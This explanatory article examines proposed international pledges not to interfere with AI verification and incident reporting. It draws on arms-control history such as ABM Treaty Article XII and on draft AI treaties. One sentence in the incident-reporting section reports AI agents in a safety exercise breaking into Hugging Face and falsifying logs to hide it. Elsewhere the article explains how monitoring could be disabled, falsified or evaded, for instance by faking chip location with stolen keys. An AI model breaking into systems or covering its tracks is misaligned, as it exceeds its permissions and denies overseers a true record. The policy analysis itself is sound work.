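# Pledges not to interfere with other states' AI verification and incident reporting

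## AI verification, incident reporting and the ways to interfere with them

A non-interference pledge on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a promise by one state not to hack, blind or falsify the means by which another state checks its AI activity or hears of its AI accidents. It would be modelled on a 1972 promise between the United States and the Soviet Union not to interfere with the satellites and other systems that each used to check the other's nuclear missiles. Suppose states A and B agree to limit the computing that either may use to train a single AI model. A sealed meter in B's largest data centre measures the electricity that the chips draw and sends the readings to A. The readings then stop, or show a nearly idle building while the chips run at full load. A cannot tell from the readings alone whether a cable broke, B's operators tampered with the meter, or a third state broke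 into the line. A may wrongly suspect B, which could end a working agreement over a fault, or wrongly trust B and be the only one keeping to the limit.

Both the limit and the meter come from existing proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers, not governments, would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes power meters that detect tampering and could transmit proof of their measurements and of being intact. Such a meter does not show what the chips compute, so an agreement would also need other methods. AI verification is the general name for all the ways one state checks what another says about its AI development, its chips or its use of AI.

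### How one state checks another

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting training runs that break the agreed rules and data centres that the agreement does not permit. It groups the methods by whether the checking state can use them alone, needs the other state to grant access, or needs rules about how manufacturers build chips.

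Satellites are the clearest example of verification a state can do alone. Commercial satellites already photograph details less than a metre across, which may be enough to identify cooling equipment, and infrared cameras detect the heat from large numbers of chips. Wasil and colleagues call methods a state can use alone "national technical means", an arms-control term, but they extend it to whistleblowers, customs records, financial intelligence and data on electricity use, some of which spies would have to obtain. A pledge not to interfere with "national technical means" would therefore protect much more under their definition than under the treaty one. These methods can find large sites but reveal little about what software runs there. A state can also make a site harder to find by building it underground or pumping the waste heat into a lake.

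Inspecting a data centre, by contrast, needs B's consent. Inspectors would check each chip's identifying number against B's declared inventory and read logs of what the chips had done. Nuclear arms control offers precedents. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts numbered, tamper-evident seals on nuclear material. But B controls the building and could remove hardware or falsify the logs before a visit.

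Location tracking is one method built into hardware. MIRI's *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, describes a version in which the chip exchanges signals with several servers at known places. The delay of each reply limits how far away the chip can be. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 1,500 kilometres. Combining the limits from several servers gives a rough position. The replies can be trusted only while the chip's private key, a secret number stored inside it, stays secret. MIRI warns that present chips could not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using it to fake the location. The method also misses chips already in circulation, unless somebody retrofits them.

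Reports from 2025 and 2026 keep most of these methods but rely more on equipment inside the other state's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, describes six layers of verification for activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for months. The layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work, including cyber intelligence. Each layer, once complete, could verify compliance by itself, so a saboteur who disabled one would still have to defeat the other five. This gives some protection even without a pledge.

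In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues prefer devices placed near the chips to new functions built into them. They estimate that states might design and install such devices in as little as several months, whereas a new generation of chips would take several years. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished top-end chip without destroying it. In one of their schemes, the devices watch the network traffic and record a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes what the data were without revealing them. The inspected state later submits the data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. A program there confirms that the data match the code and tests whether they comply with the rules, and only the verdict leaves the centre. The equipment that needs protection is therefore in a rival's building, where the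 rival's staff work every day, rather than on a satellite in orbit.

Little of this equipment is ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the full report behind MIRI's summary, judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research, though physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for verification hardware that would work between states, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, still urged faster development of verification technology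 for parties that distrust each other. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, described mechanisms that still varied in maturity.

A pledge signed now would therefore mainly protect satellites, whistleblowers and perhaps inspectors, and would cover meters and network taps later. A pledge that listed the protected equipment by name would go out of date sooner than one that protected whatever means the parties had agreed to use.

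### Incident reporting

Incident reporting means telling an authority, or another state, about a serious AI accident, loss of control or misuse. Verification tests a claim that a state has already made, whereas an incident report may be the other side's only source of the news, and it loses much of its value if it comes late. The company has to inform its own government, which then has to inform the foreign one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says a likely trigger for a report is an AI agent, a program that pursues a task on its own, gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. In a similar case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a record can be false before any state interferes with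 it. Triolo adds that both governments would first need rules obliging companies to report, and then a shared threshold for passing a report on. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, although some states have passed such laws, and in China several ministries and agencies divide the oversight between them. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

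### Spying, disabling, falsifying and concealing

Spying means reading data without permission. If someone spies on the meter, A still receives true readings, but somebody else has them too, so the harm is to secrecy. That harm can be enough to make an agreement fail, because B accepted the monitor on the understanding that it would not expose B's models, data or code. Baker and colleagues count the exposure of sensitive information among the ways verification itself could do damage.

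Disabling means stopping the data, and it harms availability. Falsifying means altering the data, or feeding the device something untrue, and it harms accuracy. Falsifying is the more dangerous, because a gap prompts questions and a plausible number does not. A little arithmetic shows how far a false reading can go. Wasil and colleagues propose estimating a site's computation from the energy it uses. If a building draws an average power *P* for a time *t*, and its chips perform *e* operations per joule of energy, the total computation is roughly

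*C = e × P × t*.

If a meter reports half the true power, the estimate is also halved, and a training run at twice the agreed limit appears to comply. Even with accurate readings, the method is imprecise, and Wasil and colleagues think it may catch only large violations.

A state can conceal its activity without touching the monitor. B, for example, can run the forbidden training in a second building that A does not know about. The meter's readings stay secret, arrive on time and are correct, but they no longer cover everything that A needs to know. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between confirming that the declared uses of compute (chips, servers and data centres) are what the state says they are and establishing that no undeclared uses exist.

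A pledge would mainly forbid covert interference, which means secretly disabling or falsifying another party's monitoring or reports. Spying alone does not count, partly because intelligence work is one of the six layers of verification in the RAND paper. Open refusal does not count either. If B turns inspectors away, it breaks its promise of access, but A knows immediately and can respond.

It also matters who runs the system being interfered with. A's satellite belongs to A alone, and B never consented to it. Both sides have approved a jointly run device, such as the meter or the neutral data centre. A verification body is an international organisation that inspects or collects monitoring data for all the parties, as the IAEA does for nuclear material; AI has no such body yet. Domestic oversight is carried out by a state's own regulators. China's regulators, for example, can inspect training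 data and algorithms, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Foreign governments may never see a regulator's files, but any warning that the regulator's government sends abroad will be based on those files.

The table matches the acts of interference to these targets. It is inferred from the weaknesses that the verification studies describe, and none of them proposes this scheme.

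| Act, and what it harms | A state's own sensors | Jointly run device | Verification body | Another state's domestic oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying (secrecy) | Learning what a satellite can detect | Copying a meter's readings or keys | Reading inspectors' files | Reading companies' reports to a regulator |
| Disabling (availability) | Blinding a satellite | Cutting off a meter's data | Taking the body's records offline | Blocking a regulator's reporting line |
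| Falsifying (accuracy) | Giving a sensor a false signal | Altering a meter's readings | Changing stored inspection results | Forging or altering incident reports |
| Concealing (completeness) | Hiding a data centre underground | Running chips beyond the meter's reach | Leaving a site out of a declaration | Renting chips in that state through a front company |

A pledge against covert interference would cover the rows for disabling and falsifying. Whether it should cover more depends on cells such as the one for spying on a jointly run device. A spy who copies last week's power readings does the agreement little harm. But a spy who copies a tracked chip's private key can counterfeit the chip's location, as Scher and Thiergart point out, even though the copying itself disables and alters nothing. Spying on secret tests can do similar harm. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep some of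 their tests for AI models hidden, because a developer who knows the tests can find ways around them. If a pledge exempted all spying, it would forbid only the falsification that followed such thefts. It would make more sense to count the theft of keys and secret tests as interference and exempt ordinary espionage, although a state might never notice that a key had been stolen.

Hiding a data centre from satellites is hard to classify as interference because the same measures can have innocent purposes. Wasil and colleagues list underground construction and disguised cooling as ways to evade detection, but a company may build underground for physical security and cool its chips with lake water because it is cheap. Satellite images may not show the difference. Some concealment may even help an agreement. Harack and colleagues want research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors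 would verify and monitor but an army could then move to undisclosed locations to keep them safe. A ban on all concealment would outlaw that arrangement. A duty to declare every site above a certain size would work better, because an undeclared site would be a breach regardless of its builders' intent. That duty would fit better in the agreement on AI itself than in a pledge not to interfere with monitoring.

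### Treaty, political commitment or norm

The same promise could take the form of a treaty, a political commitment or a norm. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A state that breaches it is legally responsible, and a serious enough breach may entitle the other side to suspend its own obligations. A political commitment is a public promise between governments that has no legal force, so a state that suffers a breach can protest or retaliate but has no treaty to invoke. Leaders can make one at a summit without a parliamentary vote. A norm is a shared expectation of conduct. It may be unwritten, and it lasts as long as most states follow it and object when one does not.

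States can agree on a norm long before they agree on a treaty. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes more than ten years of intergovernmental talks on autonomous weapons. The government experts agree that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Yet their mandate for 2024 to 2026 leaves open whether a new instrument should be legally binding, and the 42 states that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate did not specify this either. States drafting a pledge about AI monitoring would face the same choice. A norm would be harder to establish in their case, because norms grow out of conduct that other states can observe, and covert interference is designed to go unobserved.

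By early December 2026, news reports showed no government pledging not to interfere with AI monitoring. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their Washington summit in September without a formal AI agreement. Two months later in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to an interview with the US treasury secretary reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On that account, the agreement is a political commitment at most. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), so there is not yet any monitoring that either could promise not to interfere with.

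A declaration signed in San Francisco in November by the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, is closer to the subject. VOA reports that the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and that their framework also covers the energy supplies and computer networks on which AI supply chains depend. They agreed to protect their supply chains from others, but they did not promise to refrain from interfering with each other's monitoring, and China is not among them. News on AI diplomacy is mostly about the United States and China, so two other states may have made such a pledge with little notice.

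Wasil and colleagues suggest that commitments like those in START, the series of US-Russian treaties on strategic nuclear arms, could keep states from interfering with remote sensing. This would protect satellites but not the meters, inspectors and regulators on which AI verification would also depend.

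## The arms-control promise not to interfere with monitoring

The START commitment goes back to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it that May, together with an Interim Agreement on missile launchers. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had begun in 1969. Neither agreement allowed inspectors into the other country, so each government had to check the other from outside. Article XII of the ABM Treaty protected the equipment they used to do this. Article V of the Interim Agreement, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, has the same three paragraphs.

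### Article XII, paragraph by paragraph

Under the first paragraph, each side was to check compliance with the "national technical means" at its disposal, in a manner consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". This gave satellite monitoring a recognised purpose but required it to be lawful. The second paragraph forbade interference only with means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1", so a state that thought a particular satellite unlawful could argue that the promise did not cover it.

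In *Breakout*, a once-secret RAND draft from about 1976, Harris warned that if the Soviet Union learned how much sharper American satellite photographs were than its own, it might call them espionage and act against the satellite taking them. The best American photographs showed details about 15 centimetres across, and US intelligence put the Soviet best at about 90. Soviet writers had held since 1960 that espionage from space was illegal, while accepting peaceful "observation", but nobody had agreed on the line between the two. Some people argued that fourteen years of undisturbed flights had created a customary right, but Harris replied that the Soviet Union had never accepted such a custom.

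The promise also applied only to monitoring of compliance with this one treaty. A satellite that photographed a missile silo might photograph a tank division minutes later, and Harris found "virtually no legal duty" to leave it alone while it photographed the tanks. A satellite that watches data centres for an AI agreement will also photograph airfields, so a pledge in the same words would leave the same gap.

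The third paragraph forbade "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". This allowed a cover put up against the rain, because it was not deliberate concealment, and also deliberate concealment that hid nothing important, because it did not impede verification. The paragraph also said that neither side had to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep the roof. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), another RAND paper, reported that Americans came to think the Soviets took unfair advantage of this "grandfather clause".

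An AI agreement with the same exception would let each side keep building as it does now. Data centres normally have roofs, which hide the activity that matters from above, so the paragraph on concealment would prohibit little more than camouflage, decoys and newly hidden sites.

### How the two governments agreed on it

For most of the period from 1946 to 1970, American negotiators demanded on-site inspections, and Soviet negotiators usually refused, calling inspections an excuse for espionage. Perry dates the change in the American position to the late 1960s. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official, publicly suggested that the United States could rely on its own means of checking, and by the following summer the government was privately prepared to do so. It kept asking for inspections until 1970, when the Soviet Union ruled them out.

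The two sides then needed a name for the alternative. According to Perry, the word "technical" came from the Soviets. Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, identifies the ABM Treaty as the first agreement to contain the full phrase "national technical means", which he describes as a polite way of saying "spy satellites". Perry traces the phrase to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but that treaty has no verification clause.

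The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains this politeness using declassified files from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which secretly ran the American spy satellites. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, warned that using secret satellites to check a treaty would risk exposing them. He proposed a separate, open satellite system used only for verification, but the administration did not take up the idea. The intelligence agencies still wanted to hide the satellites' existence, but Congress and the public had to know about them to believe that anyone could verify a treaty.

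Moscow had its own reasons for using the euphemism. It had denounced space espionage for a decade, so naming the satellites would have meant publicly accepting something it called illegal. But the Soviet Union also flew spy satellites. American notes on the round of talks that ended in December 1970 record a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability" and an unwritten understanding on both non-interference and concealment.

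In October 1970 the Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons. In November a rocket malfunction left an American missile-warning satellite in the wrong orbit, and French newspapers then reported that somebody had interfered with a US satellite. The NRO had no indication of interference, but NATO officials began to worry that the agreement might not specifically ban it. The NRO was worried that NATO was discussing NRO satellites at all.

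The last dispute was over whether to spell out what the clause permitted. The United States drafted a statement, preserved in the CIA's *Operation of National Means* (1971), that neither side had to change its "current operating practices". Soviet negotiators had agreed not to respond to such a statement, but they changed their minds on 2 February 1972. If the United States made the statement, they would reply that Article XII was adequate as written and that lawful means needed no clarification.

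The National Reconnaissance Office memorandum *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (16 March 1972) describes how American agencies disagreed over whether to seek a statement on monitoring. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, or a unilateral one if the Soviets would stay silent. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a formal statement for the record in any case. The State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency preferred no statement. Major Harold Coyle, who wrote the memorandum, feared that without one the Soviets might one day challenge the satellites, or American listening stations in third countries.

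The treaty did not define the term. Perry calls the wording "carefully ambiguous" and says the American delegation did not inquire too closely into what Moscow meant by it. No US president publicly acknowledged the satellites until 1978.

The vagueness worked because each side knew roughly what the other had in orbit and neither had to say so. AI verification would place equipment inside data centres, and that equipment would have to be described explicitly. An operator who lets in a power meter, for example, must know where it is and what it measures, and the two governments must agree on both before anyone installs it.

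### Nets, shelters and gas fires

The treaty set up a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where each side could raise doubts in private. Its tasks included considering unintended interference with either side's monitoring. A State Department report of July 1979, printed with a U.S. Senate hearing, describes the complaints raised in the first seven years. Nearly all the complaints about monitoring concerned concealment.

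In 1974 the United States saw a substantial increase in Soviet concealment of strategic weapons programmes. The concealment had not yet prevented verification, but Washington complained, and by early 1975 its analysts concluded that the concealment was no longer expanding. In 1977 American satellites found a large net over a missile silo at a Soviet test range. The net hid the silo's dimensions, which mattered because the Interim Agreement limited how much silos could be enlarged. The Soviets maintained that the agreement did not apply to that activity, but then took the net down.

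The Soviets had a similar complaint. Since 1962 American crews had put shelters over Minuteman missile silos to keep the weather out during building work. From 1973 the shelters were larger, about 2,700 square feet instead of at most 700, and between four and twelve stood at any one time. The United States insisted that they were only for protection from the weather. It nevertheless cut their size by almost half in 1977, and when the Soviets still objected, it stopped using them in May 1979. In both cases the accused side denied a breach and then removed the cover, with little disadvantage to itself.

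The most serious suspicion, that the Soviets had used something like a laser to "blind" US satellites, turned out to be wrong. Blinding the satellites would have clearly violated the second paragraph. In 1975 American analysts examined the evidence and traced it to large fires along broken natural gas pipelines. The American press still published articles alleging a Soviet violation, and officials had to explain the fires to reporters.

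### Encryption and jamming

Encryption caused a longer dispute. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to its engineers. The other side can pick up the signals at listening stations and work out what kind of missile it is. Soviet engineers began to encode some of their telemetry, and critics in the United States called this a violation of the Interim Agreement. The State Department answered, in the same U.S. Senate record, that encoding would be inconsistent with the agreement if it impeded verification, but that it had not yet done so.

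SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, made this reading a rule. Neither side could deliberately deny telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification", but each could otherwise transmit its data with or without encoding. The rule was hard to enforce because, to show that a code impeded verification, Washington would have had to identify the measurements it was missing, and so reveal which ones it normally intercepted. More generally, Perry writes, the US arms control agency had openly asked whether proving a violation was worth revealing the intelligence method behind the proof.

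The United States never ratified SALT II, though Brezhnev had promised to comply with it. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan gave Congress a list of seven Soviet arms-control violations that included encryption. *Violating SALT* (1984), a two-page paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative advocacy organisation, adds that the Soviets had encoded more than 90 percent of the test data from the SS-X-25 missile. SALT II allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile, and the paper claims that the encoding was meant to stop Washington from showing that the SS-X-25 was a second. The paper gives no Soviet reply, and the percentage alone does not prove a violation, because the rule depended on which data were encoded. The charge was sound if they included the data needed to tell a new missile from a modified old one.

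The next treaty, START I, signed in 1991, dropped the test of effect. It largely banned the encoding of telemetry and required each side to give the other recordings of its test flights. In an AI agreement, a ban on "impeding" a network tap could lead to arguments about what the tap can detect. The agreement could avoid them by following START I and requiring states to deliver the tap's complete records each day.

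The charge of jamming was more serious but had less evidence behind it. The same Heritage paper reported that in 1983 the Soviets had begun electronic interference with US satellites, timed precisely to Soviet missile tests. It relied on two press reports and unnamed officials, and it neither identified a satellite nor described a measurement. The paper also campaigned for the Pentagon's right to test its own anti-satellite weapon, which the House of Representatives had voted to block two weeks earlier. The charge could still have been true, and jamming a monitoring satellite would have been a clear breach. But the gas fires had shown that an unexplained disturbance was weak evidence of an attack.

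The paper counts both encryption and jamming as "interference", but encrypting one's own signals is a form of concealment, since it leaves the other side's receiver untouched. According to the State Department, the treaties prohibited using an anti-satellite weapon against the other side's monitoring but not developing one. A pledge on AI monitoring would probably have the same limit, because governments will not give up hacking tools they also want for other purposes.

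### From the ABM Treaty to the end of New START

The Interim Agreement lapsed in 1977, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *ABM Treaty* records. By then, negotiators had copied the promise not to interfere with monitoring into other agreements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of missiles, repeated the promise and added to it. For certain missile bases, one side could ask the other to open the roofs of its launcher shelters and move the launchers into view of satellites. The other side had to do so within six hours and leave everything in view until twelve hours after it received the request. The INF Treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2019.

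New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Besides promising not to interfere with monitoring, each side accepted short-notice inspections and regular data exchanges, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty's ban on concealment expressly exempted weather shelters, which the two sides had quarrelled over in the 1970s.

Russia had already refused inspections when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for another year, but President Trump did not follow up. AFP's *China shuns calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses* (2026) reported Moscow's position that both countries were "no longer bound by any obligations" under the treaty. The two sides reportedly discussed an informal arrangement to keep observing the limits, but the Federation of American Scientists'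 *The Aftermath* noted that the report of those talks did not mention whether the arrangement would include verification. The White House spokeswoman replied "Not to my knowledge" when asked whether the two countries had agreed to stick to the old terms (Tandon, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, 2026).

Nothing had replaced it by the summer. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published six months after the expiry, cites a source who said there was no dialogue at all, while Washington held out for a better treaty that would include China. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. It mentions no new promise about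 satellites.

Gleason and Riesbeck, two researchers at the Aerospace Corporation, a US research centre for space policy, predicted in *Noninterference with National Technical Means* that formal prohibitions on interference would expire with New START. The paper's subtitle says that "the status quo will not survive". Wilson, in *A New Era*, agrees that the provision ended with the treaty and fears that Russia could turn further to destabilising behaviour in space as it shares fewer interests with other powers there. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the promise had also given each government some confidence that the other was not attacking the systems that warn of a nuclear strike. Without it, analysts could suspect that an attack has begun if a warning satellite stops working.

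A promise not to interfere with the monitoring of nuclear tests remains, so "Formal prohibitions will expire" slightly overstates the loss. Krepon points to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits underground nuclear tests and contains the same promise in Article II. The treaty renews every five years unless a party gives notice, and neither government appears to have done so. A companion treaty of 1976 on peaceful nuclear explosions repeats the clause. Harris argued at the time that this also gave other monitoring some protection, because systems that watch for explosions were also used to check missile limits. That argument applies only to satellites that do both jobs, and by Harris's own reasoning an attacker could claim to be interfering only with the missile monitoring.

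The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement that would rely on satellites, keep the New START limits and uphold the promise not to interfere with monitoring. The United States has proposed multilateral talks instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, and China declined in February to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage".

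### The agreements of 1971 and 1989

Two lesser-known agreements come closer to what AI incident reporting would need. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first in September 1971, eight months before the ABM Treaty, to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each must notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or if it finds signs of interference with those systems or their communications, when either event could create a risk of nuclear war.

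The duty falls on the state that suffers interference, or thinks it has, even if it does not know who is responsible. If someone had really disturbed the American warning satellite in 1970, this agreement would have given Washington a reason to ask Moscow before assuming the worst. The agreement does not forbid the interference itself. It has no expiry date and does not depend on any weapons limits, so the end of New START did not affect it.

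The second agreement dates from June 1989 and deals with dangerous military activities, mostly where the two armed forces operate near each other in peacetime. It forbids interfering with the other side's command networks in ways that could harm its personnel or damage its equipment. It defines interference as actions that hamper, interrupt or limit the systems that carry signals and information. Personnel who detect such interference and suspect the other side may notify it, and if that side finds that it is the cause, it must quickly stop. Because the interference may have been a mistake, a side can stop it without admitting to an attack. But the agreement protects military command rather than treaty monitoring, and it might not cover forging a report without hampering the network.

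Neither Article XII nor its successors define interference or mention computers. Their wording is not limited to particular methods, so on an ordinary reading, hacking a ground station until it stopped working would break the promise just as jamming would. Harris read "interference" broadly in the 1970s. The draft's examples of active interference include jamming, lasers, attacks on ground stations, taking over a satellite's commands, and inserting deceptive information into its images or intercepted signals. The last two would now count as cyber operations. This is one American analyst's view, and the two governments never jointly adopted it.

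It is less clear whether stealing information counts as interference. Harris reports that when the United States launched its first HEXAGON satellite in 1971, the Soviets apparently already knew its mission and the width of the strip it photographed. They may have learned such details by intercepting American contractors' telephone calls. The draft treats this as a security failure that made later interference easier, not as a breach of the treaty. Stealing a tracked chip's private key would probably not breach a pledge that copied Article XII either, unless the pledge added a rule against it.

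### Four conditions behind the promise

The history suggests four reasons why the promise held as well as it did, though the negotiators did not draw up this list.

First, both sides had satellites, and each stood to lose from a fight over them. Both would also have flown them without a treaty. Coyle wrote in 1972 that American collection would follow the threats to the United States "whether covered by treaty or not". Monitoring AI from orbit meets this condition for the United States and China. It would not in a pledge among many states, because most have no comparable satellites to protect and would depend on a verification body or a friendly power. Meters and network taps, unlike satellites, would exist only because of the agreement. A government that sabotaged its rival's meter would risk the meter it had in the rival's building, but both governments would still have their spies and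 satellites.

Even between the superpowers, the promise benefited one side more, the United States. At the U.S. Senate hearing, Sidney Graybeal, a former American member of the joint commission, was asked how the Soviets could check that the United States had given up its old missile silos. He answered that they could read the county records or drive out and look. American analysts could not do this in Russia, so they needed their satellites more. If one country's AI companies announce their data centres and another's do not, the second country gains less from a promise not to interfere with monitoring, and will want something else in return.

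The satellites also flew outside national territory. In 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their own country, and in the SALT talks they cited the U-2 flights as an example of espionage. Perry notes that nobody established whether they objected to the intrusion into their airspace or to the quality of the pictures. Satellites avoided the objection about airspace, but among methods of monitoring AI, only remote sensing avoids intruding on a state's territory. The host of a meter controls its power supply, its cables and the people with keys to the room. A minor accident such as a spilled drink may be enough to disable a meter, whereas disabling a satellite takes a weapon, a strong transmitter or access to its controls. A promise not to interfere would have to specify who repairs the device, how soon, and whether the chips may go on running in the meantime.

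Each side could also retaliate if the other jammed, dazzled or destroyed some of its satellites, so neither could expect to interfere for long without a response. Perry's account of deterrence assumes that no Soviet build-up could stay hidden long enough to upset the balance, because strategic weapons took years to develop and deploy. An AI training run takes months, so a state that disabled a meter for that long might finish a forbidden run before the other side had ruled out a malfunction. Retaliation in kind would not undo that run, and the victim would lose more of its own monitoring if the other side responded. Overlapping layers of monitoring, like the six in RAND's scheme for AI, would be a better safeguard.

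Finally, both governments wanted the treaty enough to make small concessions, such as removing the nets and shelters, to keep it. In a 1972 briefing to Congress quoted by the National Security Archive, the national security adviser Henry Kissinger explained that limits on missile defences would end one dangerous competition and reduce the incentive to add offensive missiles. Graybeal recalled that his Soviet counterpart took every question about compliance extremely seriously and sent the sensitive ones to the top.

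No comparable AI treaty exists, and a pledge like Article XII needs one above all. Article XII protected monitoring "for the purpose of providing assurance of compliance" with agreed limits. Some draft AI treaties copy the clause, but if two governments signed it without any limits on AI, it would protect almost nothing, because there would be no compliance to monitor. The 1971 agreement did not depend on such limits. Two governments could follow that model now by promising to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with an AI incident channel or the systems that feed it. They would not first have to agree on how much computing either may use.

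## Whether hacking can count as verification, and sabotage as enforcement

Two draft AI treaties copy the 1972 promise and add "cyber" to the kinds of monitoring it protects. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training runs of more than a trillion trillion operations and set up an international agency to check compliance. Its writers offer it as an illustration and admit that they are not well versed in international law. It is published on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. The other draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI,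 shares most of the wording but gives the United States and China far more control.

Both drafts also let a party sabotage a forbidden AI project by hacking. A state that signed either one would agree not to interfere with its rival's cyber monitoring, but in some circumstances it could attack its rival's data centre.

### What the drafts protect

Article II of each draft defines national technical means as "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities" that parties use for verification. Neither draft explains what "cyber" covers. Article X closely follows the 1972 clause, and Scher and colleagues say they borrowed its language from the ABM Treaty.

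The drafts also put monitoring inside data centres. In the book's treaty, Article VII lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. These serve the agency rather than any one party, so the promise in Article X does not cover them. A host that disabled a camera would still break its duty to accept continuous verification, but no clause specifically prohibits another party from hacking a power meter in the host's building.

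Article VII has a strong safeguard against cheating by the host. If the agency judges that its methods no longer give enough assurance, the host must switch the chips off, and the agency checks that they stay off. A host therefore gains little by breaking the monitoring equipment at its own site. But a rival could secretly break that equipment to force the host's data centre to shut down, without attacking the chips themselves. The safeguard therefore makes an explicit ban on outside interference more necessary.

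The November draft relies more on intelligence services. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort built on the spying they already do, and a joint technical body would have to give both of them everything it received. Either government could also block a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, because every member of the council must consent and the United States and China are at first its only members. The book's treaty requires only a majority of a fifteen-member council. If China blocked a visit to a Chinese site, Washington would have to rely on satellites, informants and hacking, so whether Article X protected the hacking would matter a great deal.

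The November draft also restricts inspectors more than hackers. American and Chinese inspectors must approve medium-sized training runs in person, and they may not take data or storage devices out of the building. Article X sets no such limit on a hacker who copies the same data from abroad for the same government.

### Whether removing an intruder is a breach

Suppose that A distrusts B's meter and secretly enters the network of B's data centre to see what the chips are running. Read literally, the drafts lead to an odd result:

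1. Each party promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means.
2. Those means include cyber capabilities used for verification.
3. A's entry into B's network is a cyber capability used for verification.
4. B's security staff find the intruder and remove it, which interferes with A's verification.
5. B has therefore broken its promise.

The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this conclusion, because companies remove intruders from their networks all the time. The first two premises are in the text, but the third depends on what "cyber" means. The definition ends with "other remote-sensing capabilities", so everything listed before that phrase may also have to be a way of sensing from a distance. "Cyber" would then cover watching internet traffic or examining what a data centre exposes to the public, but not a break-in. A government defending its break-ins could reply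 that reading public web pages needs no treaty protection, so "cyber" must cover more than that.

The fourth premise is unrealistic because B's staff usually cannot tell whom an intruder works for. It might be A's verification effort, a third state, or a criminal trying to steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. An intruder could be protected only if it identified itself, but B could then show it harmless files. Satellites avoid this problem because other states can track their orbits and nobody has to let them in.

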